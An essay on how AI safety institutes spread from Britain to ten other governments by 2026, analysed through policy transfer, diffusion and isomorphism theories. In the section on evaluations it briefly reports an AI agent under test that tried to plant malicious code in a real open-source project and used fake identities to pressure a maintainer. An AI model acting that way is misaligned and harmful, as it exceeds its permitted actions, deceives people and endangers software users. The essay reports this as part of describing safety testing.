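# The spread of AI safety institutes: policy transfer and institutional isomorphism

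## The British institute and the governments that followed it

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. By December 2026 ten other governments (counting the European Union as one) had founded such a body or given the job to an existing organisation. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, called the institute perhaps the first institutional model in AI governance that several governments had adopted in a similar form. Political scientists have long studied how an agency invented in one country comes to appear in others, and these institutes are a recent case.

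### What an institute does

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament as the institute opened, first set out the institute's role. It listed three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It also stated explicitly that the institute would not regulate anyone, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

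The work centres on safety evaluation, the systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, such as what it can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Under the British definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test.

To test, for example, whether a model could help an amateur break into a company's computers, testers build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model hacking tools, and instruct it to get in. They record how far it gets and where it stalls. They may then repeat the task with the developer's safeguards turned down, because testers can learn about the safeguards from a refusal but little about the model's skill. The result is an estimate of the model's ability, which a minister or a company can weigh against other considerations.

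According to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, real tests are often this permissive, which carries its own danger. In July 2026, the British institute was testing an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) with access to the live internet. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

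Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* also lists other kinds of evaluation: automated capability tests, red-teaming (in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour) and "uplift" studies (which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do). The British plans of 2023 covered whether a model could help with crime or weapons, the strength of safeguards, the loss of human control over a system, and effects on society such as bias, manipulation and lost privacy.

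Ministers wanted this work inside government for practical reasons. The companies that built the leading models ran most of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, and the government thought only a state could do them.

### From taskforce to institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose systems, like those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on massive sets of data. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave the taskforce the job of speeding up Britain's own capability in this technology. Safety was mentioned as a quality of the AI to be developed, with the taskforce helping the country "build and adopt next generation of safe AI".

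On 7 September ministers renamed the government's AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, as they later reported to the UK Parliament. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute, and the government launched it on 2 November at the AI safety summit he was hosting at Bletchley Park. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), then the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the change was a transition to a more permanent structure.

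The institute had staff on its first day because the taskforce's research team became its core. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, also stayed on. Leading AI companies had already pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government intended to secure the same access for the institute. Two other parts of the taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed in the ministry. The institute that other governments saw in November 2023 was the result of a seven-month process. A government that wanted a similar institute but had no taskforce to convert would have to find staff first.

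Britain also wanted the institute to strengthen its international standing. The founding paper promised to make the country "a global hub for safety research", and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the plan as a way to cement Britain's position as a world leader in AI safety. The United States and Singapore agreed to partner with the new institute at its launch, and the United States announced its own institute the same week.

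### What the first three had in common

Japan followed in February 2024. By October, Araujo and colleagues had described the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" that shared four features.

All three institutes were governmental. The British one belonged to the science and technology ministry, the American one to the national standards agency, and the Japanese one to an agency for promoting information technology. Araujo and colleagues thought this had probably helped them negotiate access to models, since companies that refused might face stronger enforcement later. The institutes were also technical and centred on specialists. The Americans hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British hired Geoffrey Irving, another prominent safety researcher. All three focused on the safety of the most advanced systems and left the rest of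 AI policy to other agencies. They had no regulatory powers, which, according to the paper, spared them bureaucracy and much political trouble.

This description covers very young organisations and fits their mandates better than their output. By October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use evaluations from its partners abroad. Some of the resemblance is also a selection effect, because Araujo and colleagues defined their group around the bodies that looked alike and set aside those of the EU, Canada, France and Singapore as different or too obscure to analyse.

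### The adopters to December 2026

Adopters are hard to count because governments have used the title for quite different things. The table lists a body as operating once its government has opened it or appointed its head.

| Body and its name at founding | Origin | Announced | Operating | Host | Legal powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Safety Institute | New, out of a 2023 taskforce | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office from July 2026 | None |
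| United States: US AI Safety Institute | New | November 2023 | February 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | None |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | New | By February 2024 | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| European Union: AI Office | Regulator with institute duties added | Early 2024 | By May 2024 | European Commission | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
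| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Relabelled | May 2024, as an institute | June 2022, as a research centre | Nanyang Technological University, with the media and communications authority | None |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | New | April 2024 | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None known |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | New | May 2024 | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None known |
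| France: AI Evaluation Center, then a national institute, INESIA | Begun inside existing laboratories | By July 2024; INESIA in January 2025 | July 2024; INESIA in 2025 | Inria and LNE, two state laboratories, for the first centre | None known |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Hub linking existing institutions | 30 January 2025 | No clear date | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | None known |
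| Australia: AI Safety Institute | New | 25 November 2025 | By July 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None known |
| Germany: AI Safety and Security Institute | Nucleus inside two existing agencies | 8 June 2026 | August 2026, nucleus only | Federal Office for Information Security and Federal Network Agency | None |

Six of the eleven were new organisations. Canada took seven months from announcement to opening, and South Korea took six. Britain, which already had a taskforce, took one week. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that by the following July the government had established the institute and an assistant minister was calling it "a national testing capability".

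Singapore and the EU instead gave the role to existing bodies. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre dates from June 2022, well before Britain had a taskforce. The European Commission designed its AI Office around the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, the Commission gave the office its institute duties only when governments announced an international network of such bodies. Judging by the same comparison, a relabelled body could still do substantive work. Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, though the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch.

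France, India and Germany fall in between, since each drew heavily on existing institutions. Germany shows how hard it can be to distinguish an announced institute from a working one. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026. In early August a ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed that a "nucleus" was already at work, using capacity at the cybersecurity office and the network regulator. The formal announcement came on 31 August, but the institute's permanent legal form, exact mandate and location remained open. Wählisch noted that in September four cities were still competing to host it.

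The lack of regulatory power has spread more widely than the other three features of the first wave. The EU AI Office is the clear exception because it can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, and companies that break the rules risk fines. Wählisch points out that the British institute may find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the developer delay a release. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. This request is weaker than a legal power to hold a model back.

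Australia's AI Safety Institute will probably leave enforcement to regulators, though its role is less clear. Its stated goals include testing new models and supporting regulators, but the government's announcement promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like enforcement.

The institutes' hosts vary much more than their powers do. They include a standards agency, a university, a telecommunications laboratory and a cybersecurity office, and some institutes have changed hosts. Both founding governments have recently moved their institutes closer to the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published in July 2026, moved the British institute to the Cabinet Office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration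 planned to transfer three senior officials of the American institute, which had by then been renamed twice, to the White House. The institute remained in the Commerce Department, though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff answered informally to a White House office.

Some longer lists of adopters include countries with no identifiable institute. Kenya is the most common example. According to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, represented by its technology envoy. The Network's 2024 mission statement described its members as institutes and "government mandated offices", so a country could join without having an institute. Wählisch counts Kenya among the countries that have one, but there is no sign of a Kenyan body with a name,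 a host and an opening date. The case for including Italy is weaker still. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy, like Germany, signed a statement of intent on such institutes at the Seoul summit of May 2024 but was not an initial member of the Network.

Kore and Dhawan add Brazil and Israel. In 2025, their "second wave" also included Germany, before the German government had made any decision, so the label seems to cover possible institutes as well as existing ones. The planned Brazilian institute they describe would focus on environmental applications, a different job from that of the other institutes. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues examined a Chinese AI Safety Network that some analysts treated as equivalent to a safety institute, and found little government involvement in it.

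### The work or the standing

These governments may have wanted an institute for the work it does or for the standing it confers, and Germany's decision supports either reading. Pralle and colleagues present it as fulfilling a commitment made at Seoul to support such institutes and the links between them, which would make it a way to keep Germany's place among its peers. Wählisch connects the wider German interest to a public debate over Claude Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, and the cyberattacks it might make possible on the country's financial system. Concern about such attacks is a reason to want an institute that can test models. Both motives also appear in Britain's founding paper.

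The difference would affect what a government built. One that wanted the testing would get nothing until it had skilled staff and access to models, whereas one that wanted the standing could gain much of the benefit on the day it announced an institute. CFG suggests in passing that countries set up institutes in competition with one another, each hoping to shape international rules to its own vision, but does not test the idea. Araujo and colleagues wrote that the British process had heavily influenced all three of the first institutes, but that explaining why such institutes had emerged was "beyond the scope" of their paper.

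## Three theories of why governments copy one another

Political scientists have developed two theories of how policies and institutions spread between governments, policy transfer and policy diffusion, and sociologists a related one, institutional isomorphism. Researchers on policy transfer usually follow a single government and ask how it used knowledge from abroad. Diffusion researchers compare many governments to see whether adoption in some places made adoption elsewhere more likely. The sociologists study organisations more than policies, and ask why organisations become similar. All of this work is much older than AI safety institutes, so its implications for them are inferences from theory rather than reported findings.

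### Policy transfer

Policy transfer occurs when one government uses knowledge about another's policies or institutions to design its own. In *Learning from abroad*, Dolowitz and Marsh (2000) observed that writers on "lesson-drawing", convergence, diffusion and transfer were all describing some version of this process. Benson and Jordan (2011) credit the pair's first review of the field, in 1996, with helping to turn rather disparate work into a research subject.

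The framework is mostly a set of questions about why policymakers engage in transfer, who takes part, what they transfer and from where, how complete the transfer is, what makes it easier or harder, and how it affects whether the policy later succeeds. The things a government can transfer include goals, administrative techniques, institutions, ideas and negative lessons, in which officials look at a foreign policy and decide to avoid it. A government that studied Britain's institute and decided against having one would therefore count as a case of transfer, although it would not appear on a list of adopters.

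Dolowitz and Marsh arrange the motives for policy transfer on a range from voluntary to coerced. At the voluntary end, officials with a problem search abroad for solutions and choose the best one. Since their information is never complete, in practice they choose among the solutions they happen to know. Further along, a government still acts freely but feels it has to act, perhaps because it wants other countries to accept it. Treaty duties and loan conditions are more coercive still, and at the far end one government imposes a policy on another. A single transfer can combine voluntary and coercive elements, as Stone (2003) notes. Germany's institute would probably fall somewhere in the middle, since the government apparently signed the Seoul statement voluntarily but then had a commitment to keep.

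Dolowitz and Marsh treat the degree of transfer separately from the motive, and distinguish four degrees:

- **Copying** is direct and complete transfer. A government that copied the British institute would reproduce its functions, its place inside a ministry and its lack of regulatory powers.
- **Emulation**, as Dolowitz and Marsh use the word, means taking over the idea behind a policy and working out the details at home. A government might accept that the state should be able to test AI models, but put the testers in a university.
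- **Combination** mixes elements from several places, for example British-style testing with the EU's power to demand documents. Stone's summary of the 1996 version lists "synthesis and hybridisation" at this point.
- **Inspiration** is the loosest degree. A foreign example prompts a government to act, but what it builds owes little to the original.

These degrees are useful for describing an institute but much less useful for explaining it. A near-identical copy could come from a government that had studied the British results for a year, or from one that needed something to announce at a summit. Telling those cases apart requires an account of the mechanism, and the diffusion literature has the most developed one.

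### Policy diffusion

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, set out to explain why so much of the world adopted free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. They define diffusion as other countries' earlier choices systematically influencing a government's decisions, rather than each government deciding independently in response to its own circumstances. They see four ways this can happen: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

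In coercion, a powerful government controls something that a weaker government needs, such as money, market access, security or expertise, and makes it conditional on the weaker government adopting a policy that it would otherwise have refused. The powerful government may act directly or through an organisation that it influences, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Softer versions lack some of these elements. When large countries settle on a common standard, as they did with the Basel Accord on financial regulation, smaller ones may join because everyone expects them to, even if nobody intended to pressure them. Large countries' own policies can also change the situation for others. Simmons and colleagues give the example of Mexico, which liberalised its economy after the United States and Canada had formed a free trade area.

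A claim of coercion requires strong evidence. The researcher has to identify the actor applying the pressure, show that this actor favoured the policy, and trace how the pressure affected the decision to adopt it. The adopters should also be unusually dependent on that actor. Even then the case may be ambiguous, since some governments accept IMF loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions.

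Competition spreads policies between equals. Suppose several countries regulate business about equally heavily, so companies have little reason to move. One country then cuts its rules. Its rivals fear losing investment and jobs, so they follow, even if they preferred the old rules. The new policy need not help business, as long as investors believe it does. In the same symposium, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so.

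The standard form of this mechanism fits the institutes badly. Competition theorists assume that a policy will affect trade or investment fairly soon, and that governments can tell who their competitors are. But a testing body without regulatory powers barely changes what it costs an AI company to operate in a country. A looser version, in which governments compete for influence over international rules, seems more plausible and is roughly what CFG suggested. But influence over rules is much harder to observe than investment, so this version is also harder to refute.

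Learning is a change in beliefs. Another country's policy produces evidence, and officials elsewhere become more or less confident that the policy works. Economists describe the ideal case with Bayes' rule, in which the belief after seeing some evidence depends on the belief beforehand and on how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence:

P(works | good report) = P(good report | works) × P(works) ÷ P(good report)

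Suppose an official sees a 30 per cent chance that a testing body without legal powers can get useful access to unreleased models. The official expects a foreign institute to report success with probability 0.8 if such a body can get access, and still with probability 0.2 if it cannot, because institutes like to report success. One good report raises the official's estimate to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent. A second raises it to about 87 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. If the second institute relied on tests that the first had run, its report should raise the estimate much less. This matters for the Japanese institute, for instance, which planned to use its partners' evaluations.

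Officials cannot collect all the evidence, so they look at prominent successes, or at countries whose officials they already talk to. They can also learn the wrong lesson. In a study by Lee and Strang, discussed by Simmons and colleagues, governments that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s responded strongly to evidence that cuts had improved economic performance, and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. If each government treats the decisions of a few leaders as evidence and ignores what it knows itself, many may adopt a policy on very little information, and ten institutes would then be no better evidence for the model than two or three.

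Emulation means adopting a policy because it seems proper or prestigious, regardless of the evidence of its results. The theory is that officials often cannot judge which of two policies works better, although they believe they can, so they rely on shared ideas about what a modern state ought to do. Experts can shape these ideas by defining a problem and offering a solution. A powerful country can serve as an example, and governments also tend to follow countries they regard as peers, often those with a similar language, history or religion. Between 1950 and 1970, for instance, countries expanded mass schooling whatever their ideology, political system or level of development.

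A government can emulate a policy it has no means of carrying out. Strang and Chang, cited by Simmons and colleagues, found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues think this may show how strong an international norm can be even where governments lack the money to honour it, and they are reluctant to call it bad faith.

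Learning and emulation are the hardest to tell apart. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes them by what a government focuses on. A government that learns looks at the action, meaning the policy and its consequences, while one that imitates (the paper's word for emulation) looks at the actor and wants to resemble it. For example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burned has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated.

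Shipan and Volden looked for all four mechanisms in the spread of three kinds of antismoking law across the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population that already lived under such a law elsewhere in the state, competition by the number of people in nearby cities without one, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had acted. When they considered imitation alone, a law in the nearest bigger city made adoption about three times as likely. Accounting for the other mechanisms shrank this effect by more than half, mainly because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. The imitation effect was also short-lived. When they predicted adoption from conditions two years earlier, it fell further, by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more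 readily and imitated less, which Shipan and Volden attribute partly to their bigger and more professional governments.

Shipan and Volden observed only that city officials had an opportunity to learn, not what they learned, and this weakness matters a good deal for AI safety institutes. They defend their approach on the grounds that antismoking laws turned out to work and that cities seldom repealed them. Nobody can yet say the same of safety institutes with much confidence. If later adopters followed a growing number of earlier ones, that alone would not show that they had learned anything. State governments in the study also used coercion mostly to stop cities from acting, rather than to make them act. State laws that barred stricter local rules cut the odds of a city law by 94 per cent.

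Other researchers have applied the same four mechanisms to policies that come with their own agencies, which are a closer comparison for AI safety institutes. *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws* reports that the number of countries with such laws grew from around twenty in 1980 to over a hundred in 2006, and many of them also established independent authorities. Ten governments followed Britain in creating AI safety institutes within about three years, which is fast, but there are still far too few cases for the kind of analysis Shipan and Volden did with 675 cities.

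### Institutional isomorphism

Sociologists studied a similar problem, which was why organisations become so alike. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, traces one origin of Walter Powell and Paul DiMaggio's theory to 1979, when Powell was a new assistant professor at Yale. He used to watch brightly dressed students go into the bathrooms before job interviews with consulting firms and come out in navy blue and white. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that the main pressure to become alike now came from the state and the professions rather than the market. Once organisations form a recognisable field, they argued, leaders' efforts to change and improve their own organisations make them more alike.

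DiMaggio and Powell called this institutional isomorphism and described three processes behind it. The blog post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices* quotes their definitions. Coercive isomorphism comes from "political influence and the problem of legitimacy", mimetic isomorphism from "standard responses to uncertainty", and normative isomorphism from professionalisation.

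Harrison's account of WNET, a large public television station in New York, shows how the three processes can occur together. The station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so managers had reason to avoid upsetting critics in Washington. This is coercive pressure even if no critic gave an order. Managers also faced an uncertain future, and organisations in that position tend to copy others that seem to be coping, which is the mimetic process. The normative process works through employees, who take their habits from one organisation to another, and through consultants, who recommend to one client what they recommended to the last. WNET's consultants proposed replacing its small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters.

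All of these processes could shape an AI safety institute at once. A government may feel pressure from allies, be unsure how to test a frontier model, and hire people who have worked for the same few companies. The WNET case is a reason not to look for a single cause, but it also shows how easily the theory can fit almost any resemblance. The theory explains nothing if any similarity between two institutes counts as isomorphism, so it is useful only when researchers can say which process was at work and what would have happened without it.

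### Where the vocabularies clash

"Emulation" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. Dolowitz and Marsh use it to describe how much a government took from abroad, namely the idea but not the details. Simmons and colleagues use it to describe why the government acted. A government can emulate in one sense without doing so in the other. If it spent a year studying British test results and then built something different on the same principle, Dolowitz and Marsh would call that emulation, but Simmons and colleagues would call it learning. If it reproduced the British institute down to its name for prestige, that would be copying for Dolowitz and Marsh and emulation for Simmons and colleagues. From here on, "emulation" refers to the motive, and "adapting the idea" refers to taking the idea without the details.

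Simmons and colleagues' emulation is also broader than any single process in DiMaggio and Powell. It covers much of the mimetic process, in which organisations unsure about their goals or methods imitate others that seem successful, and much of the normative process, in which shared professions spread an idea of good practice. The distinction matters because the two processes leave different evidence. An uncertain government can copy a leader without any contact with the leader's staff, whereas shared professions work through people who meet, train together and change jobs. Both processes also differ from the wish for standing, where a government wants an institute because a serious country is supposed to have one. From here on, "emulation" means only this last motive.

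"Coercive" also means different things in different theories. For Simmons and colleagues, coercion needs a stronger party with some hold over a weaker one. DiMaggio and Powell's coercive isomorphism is wider and, in Yorgancıoğlu's summary, includes informal pressure from organisations that one has to work with and the expectations of society at large. Simmons and colleagues would put many of those expectations under emulation. The narrower meaning is better for the institutes, because otherwise any government that cared what its allies thought would count as coerced. Some scholars leave coercion out, and Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on learning, emulation and competition only. That is defensible if diffusion means that governments respond to one another's choices, since a powerful state could push ten others into the same policy without any of them looking at the rest. But governments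 may have been pressured to join or keep up with a group in this case, and excluding coercion by definition would assume that they were not.

Learning and competition have no real counterpart among DiMaggio and Powell's three processes. A researcher who looked only for those processes could never find that governments copied an institute because it worked, which is a reason not to rely on isomorphism alone.

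Some cases will stay ambiguous even with fixed definitions. Aydin, in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, points out that it is often hard to tell whether a foreign model was imposed, imitated with little thought or chosen after reflection. Simmons and colleagues concede the same. Learning gradually turns into emulation as officials rely more on shortcuts and on countries they feel close to.

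### Function and legitimacy

Governments may copy one another because they want the work done (learning) or because they want the standing that comes from being seen doing it (emulation). These motives differ, but they are hard to separate cleanly because standing can help a government get the work done.

An organisation has legitimacy when relevant audiences accept that it is proper and deserves support. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, explains that organisations need legitimacy to operate, and that they adapt both to the technical demands of their work and to what they think society expects. Scott and Davis connect the three processes to different kinds of legitimacy. The coercive process rests on legal sanction and the normative process on moral approval, while an organisation that copies a familiar form gains legitimacy from being recognisable.

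Being recognisable helps a new institute a great deal. A finance ministry can more easily approve a budget for a kind of body that other countries already have. Researchers who could work for an AI company can see what the job is and whom they would work with abroad. Most importantly, an institute without legal powers depends on companies to let it test their models, and companies have to decide which of many requests for access to take seriously. So a government could found an institute mainly for show, and within two years the recognition it gained could bring in the staff and access needed for real testing. Good tests would then add to the institute's reputation, which could bring in more staff and access.

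Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that what makes an organisation look legitimate can get in the way of efficient work. Organisations often cope by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between their formal structure and what they actually do. An AI safety institute might, for example, send its few experts to international meetings to keep up its standing, and have nobody left to run tests.

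An institute's later performance is therefore weak evidence of the government's motive for creating it, unless one also knows how the institute got its money, staff and access to models. A capable institute may have begun as a symbolic gesture, and a sincere attempt at testing may fail because companies refuse access.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table lists what to expect if a given mechanism were the main reason for adoption. These predictions are inferences from the theories. Some follow directly, such as the quick burst of imitation that Shipan and Volden found among cities, but others, especially those about capacity, are more speculative.

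| Mechanism | Timing of adoption | Stated reasons | Closeness of the design | Reaction when the model changes | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | After a demand or deadline from a stronger party; dependent governments first | Obligations and commitments | Close on the points the stronger party cares about, loose elsewhere | Follows if the stronger party's demands change; may lapse if pressure ends | As much as the stronger party checks or pays for |
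| Competition | Soon after a rival adopts | Investment, national advantage, influence over rules | Similar where it attracts companies or influence, with attempts to outdo rivals | Matches changes by rivals, ignores those by others | Concentrated on work that companies or rule-makers value |
| Learning | After results are available, and continuing for years | Specific results or failures abroad | Keeps what worked and changes what did not suit | Follows only if the change seems to improve results | Enough for the functions that the evidence supported |
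| Mimetic isomorphism | A quick burst after a prominent body appears, before results | The leader's example and the novelty of the problem | Close, including features with no clear local use | Follows the leader, even without evidence that the change helps | Uneven, since the copy may lack what made the original work |
| Emulation for standing | Around summits and other public occasions | Leadership, responsibility, a place among peers | Close in name and visible form, loose inside | Changes its name or stated purpose when prestige shifts | Low, unless recognition brings in money, staff and access |
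| Normative isomorphism | After staff move or experts agree on shared methods | Scientific and professional standards | Closer in testing methods than in legal form | Keeps its methods unless professional opinion also changes | Follows the supply of trained people |

The column of stated reasons probably deserves the least weight, because almost any government would rather say it had studied the evidence than that it wanted to keep up with its neighbours. Officials may also sincerely believe they are choosing the best policy when they are following a norm. A stated reason counts for more when it is unflattering or specific, for instance when officials cite a particular British test and explain how it altered their plans.

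Timing can rule out some explanations. The earliest adopters are unlikely to have learned from what institutes achieved, because there were no results yet, though they could have learned how Britain recruited staff or approached companies. Timing helps much less with late adopters such as Australia or Germany. By then governments had more to learn from, but they also had a network to join and more peers to match.

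Similarity between two institutes is evidence of imitation mainly when the shared feature makes little sense locally. If two governments both need people who can test models, that need is enough to explain why both hire them. But if a government with a strong AI regulator created a separate institute without powers, as Britain had, imitation would be a much better explanation than local need.

A change in the institute that others copied may be the most useful test, because it separates mechanisms that looked identical at the start. Gilardi notes that researchers can study the abandonment of a policy in the same way as its adoption, and the same applies to renaming and reorganisation. The American institute, for example, has been renamed. A government that founded its own institute to gain standing should be tempted to change that institute's name or purpose too, while one that learned from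 test results would have no reason to unless the tests had also changed. Testers who share methods with their American colleagues should carry on much as before, whatever the institutes are called.

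## Copying, or separate reactions to the same events

All of these mechanisms assume that governments influenced one another, which may be wrong. From late 2022, officials in many countries watched the same few companies release increasingly capable models. A government worried by this might have hired people to test the models even if Britain had never opened an institute.

This shared-cause explanation is incomplete. Britain gathered 28 countries at the Bletchley summit, but only ten of them had an institute by December 2026 (the eleventh adopter, the EU, is not a country). The other 18 had seen the same advances in AI, so the explanation works only if countries reacted differently because of their wealth, their AI industries or something else about them. It also does not explain the shared name, since a government that needs testers does not have to call them an AI safety institute. But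 a borrowed name is only weak evidence that the body would not otherwise exist, because a government that was going to set up a testing unit anyway might well choose a name that its partners abroad would recognise.

Governments may also act alike because they coordinate. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, reserve the word "diffusion" for governments that influence one another without coordinating. According to McCann (2014), in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, Elkins and Simmons distinguish diffusion from similar responses to similar conditions and from coordinated action, where governments cooperate or one coerces another.

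### Galton's problem

The difficulty of telling influence from a shared cause is known as Galton's problem. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, traces it to an 1889 anthropology conference, where Francis Galton responded to a talk by objecting that the customs of different societies might all come from a single model. In that case, someone comparing many societies would have only one independent observation.

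If ten of eleven governments founded their institutes by copying Britain, a researcher who counts all eleven as separate evidence that advances in AI lead governments to found institutes is counting one confirmation eleven times. Someone who already believes in copying can just as easily make the opposite mistake, and count ten governments as followers when all eleven were reacting to the same AI models.

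Franzese and Hays, in the newsletter of the IPSA Committee on Concepts & Methods (2008), distinguish three reasons why connected governments might make similar choices. They may face the same conditions (common exposure), they may influence one another (contagion), or the choice itself may have connected them (selection). Selection is a risk in studying the institutes, because officials who run one go on to meet their counterparts in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A researcher who measured these contacts in 2026 would find the adopters closely connected, but adoption would have created some of the connections. Membership in the Network can also come first. GZERO Media listed Australia as a member in 2024, a year before Australia announced an institute.

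Franzese and Hays also found that a statistical model ignoring influence exaggerates the importance of domestic conditions, while one that measures shared conditions badly tends to exaggerate influence. The second error seems much more likely for the institutes, because earlier adopters are easy to count but nobody has a good measure of how worried each cabinet was about AI in the spring of 2024.

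### Separate learners can look like copiers

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) made this objection precise. In its model, governments choose policies over two periods, knowing where each policy stands ideologically but not how well it will work. In one version a government learns only from its own experience, and in the other it can also learn from what others try. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

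McCann explains how governments reacting separately to the same events can seem to be copying each other. Some have stronger reasons to act than others, so some will act earlier even if none is copying. When many governments face similar pressures, adoptions can start slowly, speed up and then level off, forming the S-shaped curve that people often associate with imitation. Neighbours and allies may adopt at about the same time because they have similar problems. The spread of the institutes has some of these features, so we can learn little about copying from its general shape.

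*Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam 2016) shows how a standard statistical test can mistake separate learning for learning from neighbours. Adam placed 49 imaginary states on a grid and gave them all the worse of two policies, with ten chances to switch. In some runs the states learned only from their own experience, and in others mainly from their neighbours. When states could see exactly how well policies worked, on average about 20 per cent of the separate learners ended up with the better policy, against more than 90 per cent of those learning mainly from neighbours. When the information was noisy, this gap narrowed, and a regression found a statistically significant effect of neighbours among states that had never looked at their neighbours.

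Adam concludes that false results of this kind are most likely when a large share of states adopt a policy within a short time. Only about a third of the Bletchley countries have an institute, but every G7 country except Italy does. A study of the G7 alone would therefore find a cluster whether or not its members had copied one another.

Both works also suggest better tests. If governments learn from one another, they should be more likely to adopt a policy that has succeeded elsewhere, and similar governments should abandon a failed one together. In Adam's noisy runs, states changed policy two or three times in more than 60 per cent of cases when they watched their neighbours, but twice in only 4 of 4,900 cases when they learned separately. These tests need a measure of success and a fair number of reversals, but governments have so far mostly renamed or moved their institutes rather than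 giving them up.

Learning can also slow adoption. In the version of Volden and colleagues' model where governments can learn from each other, a government may wait and let another try the policy first. This is another reason to doubt that the earliest adopters were learning from results.

### A model that includes both explanations

The standard statistical approach is event-history analysis. Berry and Berry (1990) used it to study American state lotteries in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*. For each year from 1964 to 1986, they took every state without a lottery and asked what affected its chance of adopting one that year. This chance is called the hazard rate, and the states that have not yet adopted are called the risk set.

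Berry and Berry's method puts domestic conditions and earlier adopters in the same equation. A state was more likely to adopt a lottery when more of its neighbours had one, even after allowing for income, public finances, religion, party control and the timing of elections. If neighbouring states had adopted lotteries only because they were similar, the apparent effect of neighbours should have almost disappeared once the equation accounted for those similarities.

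A version for AI safety institutes also needs a term for shocks that reach every country at once:

ln[h(i,t) ÷ (1 − h(i,t))] = a + b·x(i) + c·s(t) + d·n(i,t)

n(i,t) = the sum, over all other countries j, of w(i,j) × y(j,t−1)

The symbols mean the following:

- **i** is a country that has not yet adopted, **j** is any other country, and **t** is a period, such as half a year.
- **h(i,t)** is the hazard rate, the chance that country i adopts in period t. The left side of the equation is the natural logarithm (**ln**) of the odds of adopting, which keeps the chance between 0 and 1.
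- **a** sets the chance when everything else is zero.
- **x(i)** is a trait of the country, such as the size of its AI industry, and **b** is the strength of its effect.
- **s(t)** is the size of the shared shock in that period, and **c** is the strength of its effect. The release of Claude Mythos, which set off the German debate, might count as one.
- **y(j,t−1)** is 1 if country j had adopted by the end of the previous period and 0 if it had not.
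- **w(i,j)** is how much attention country i pays to country j.
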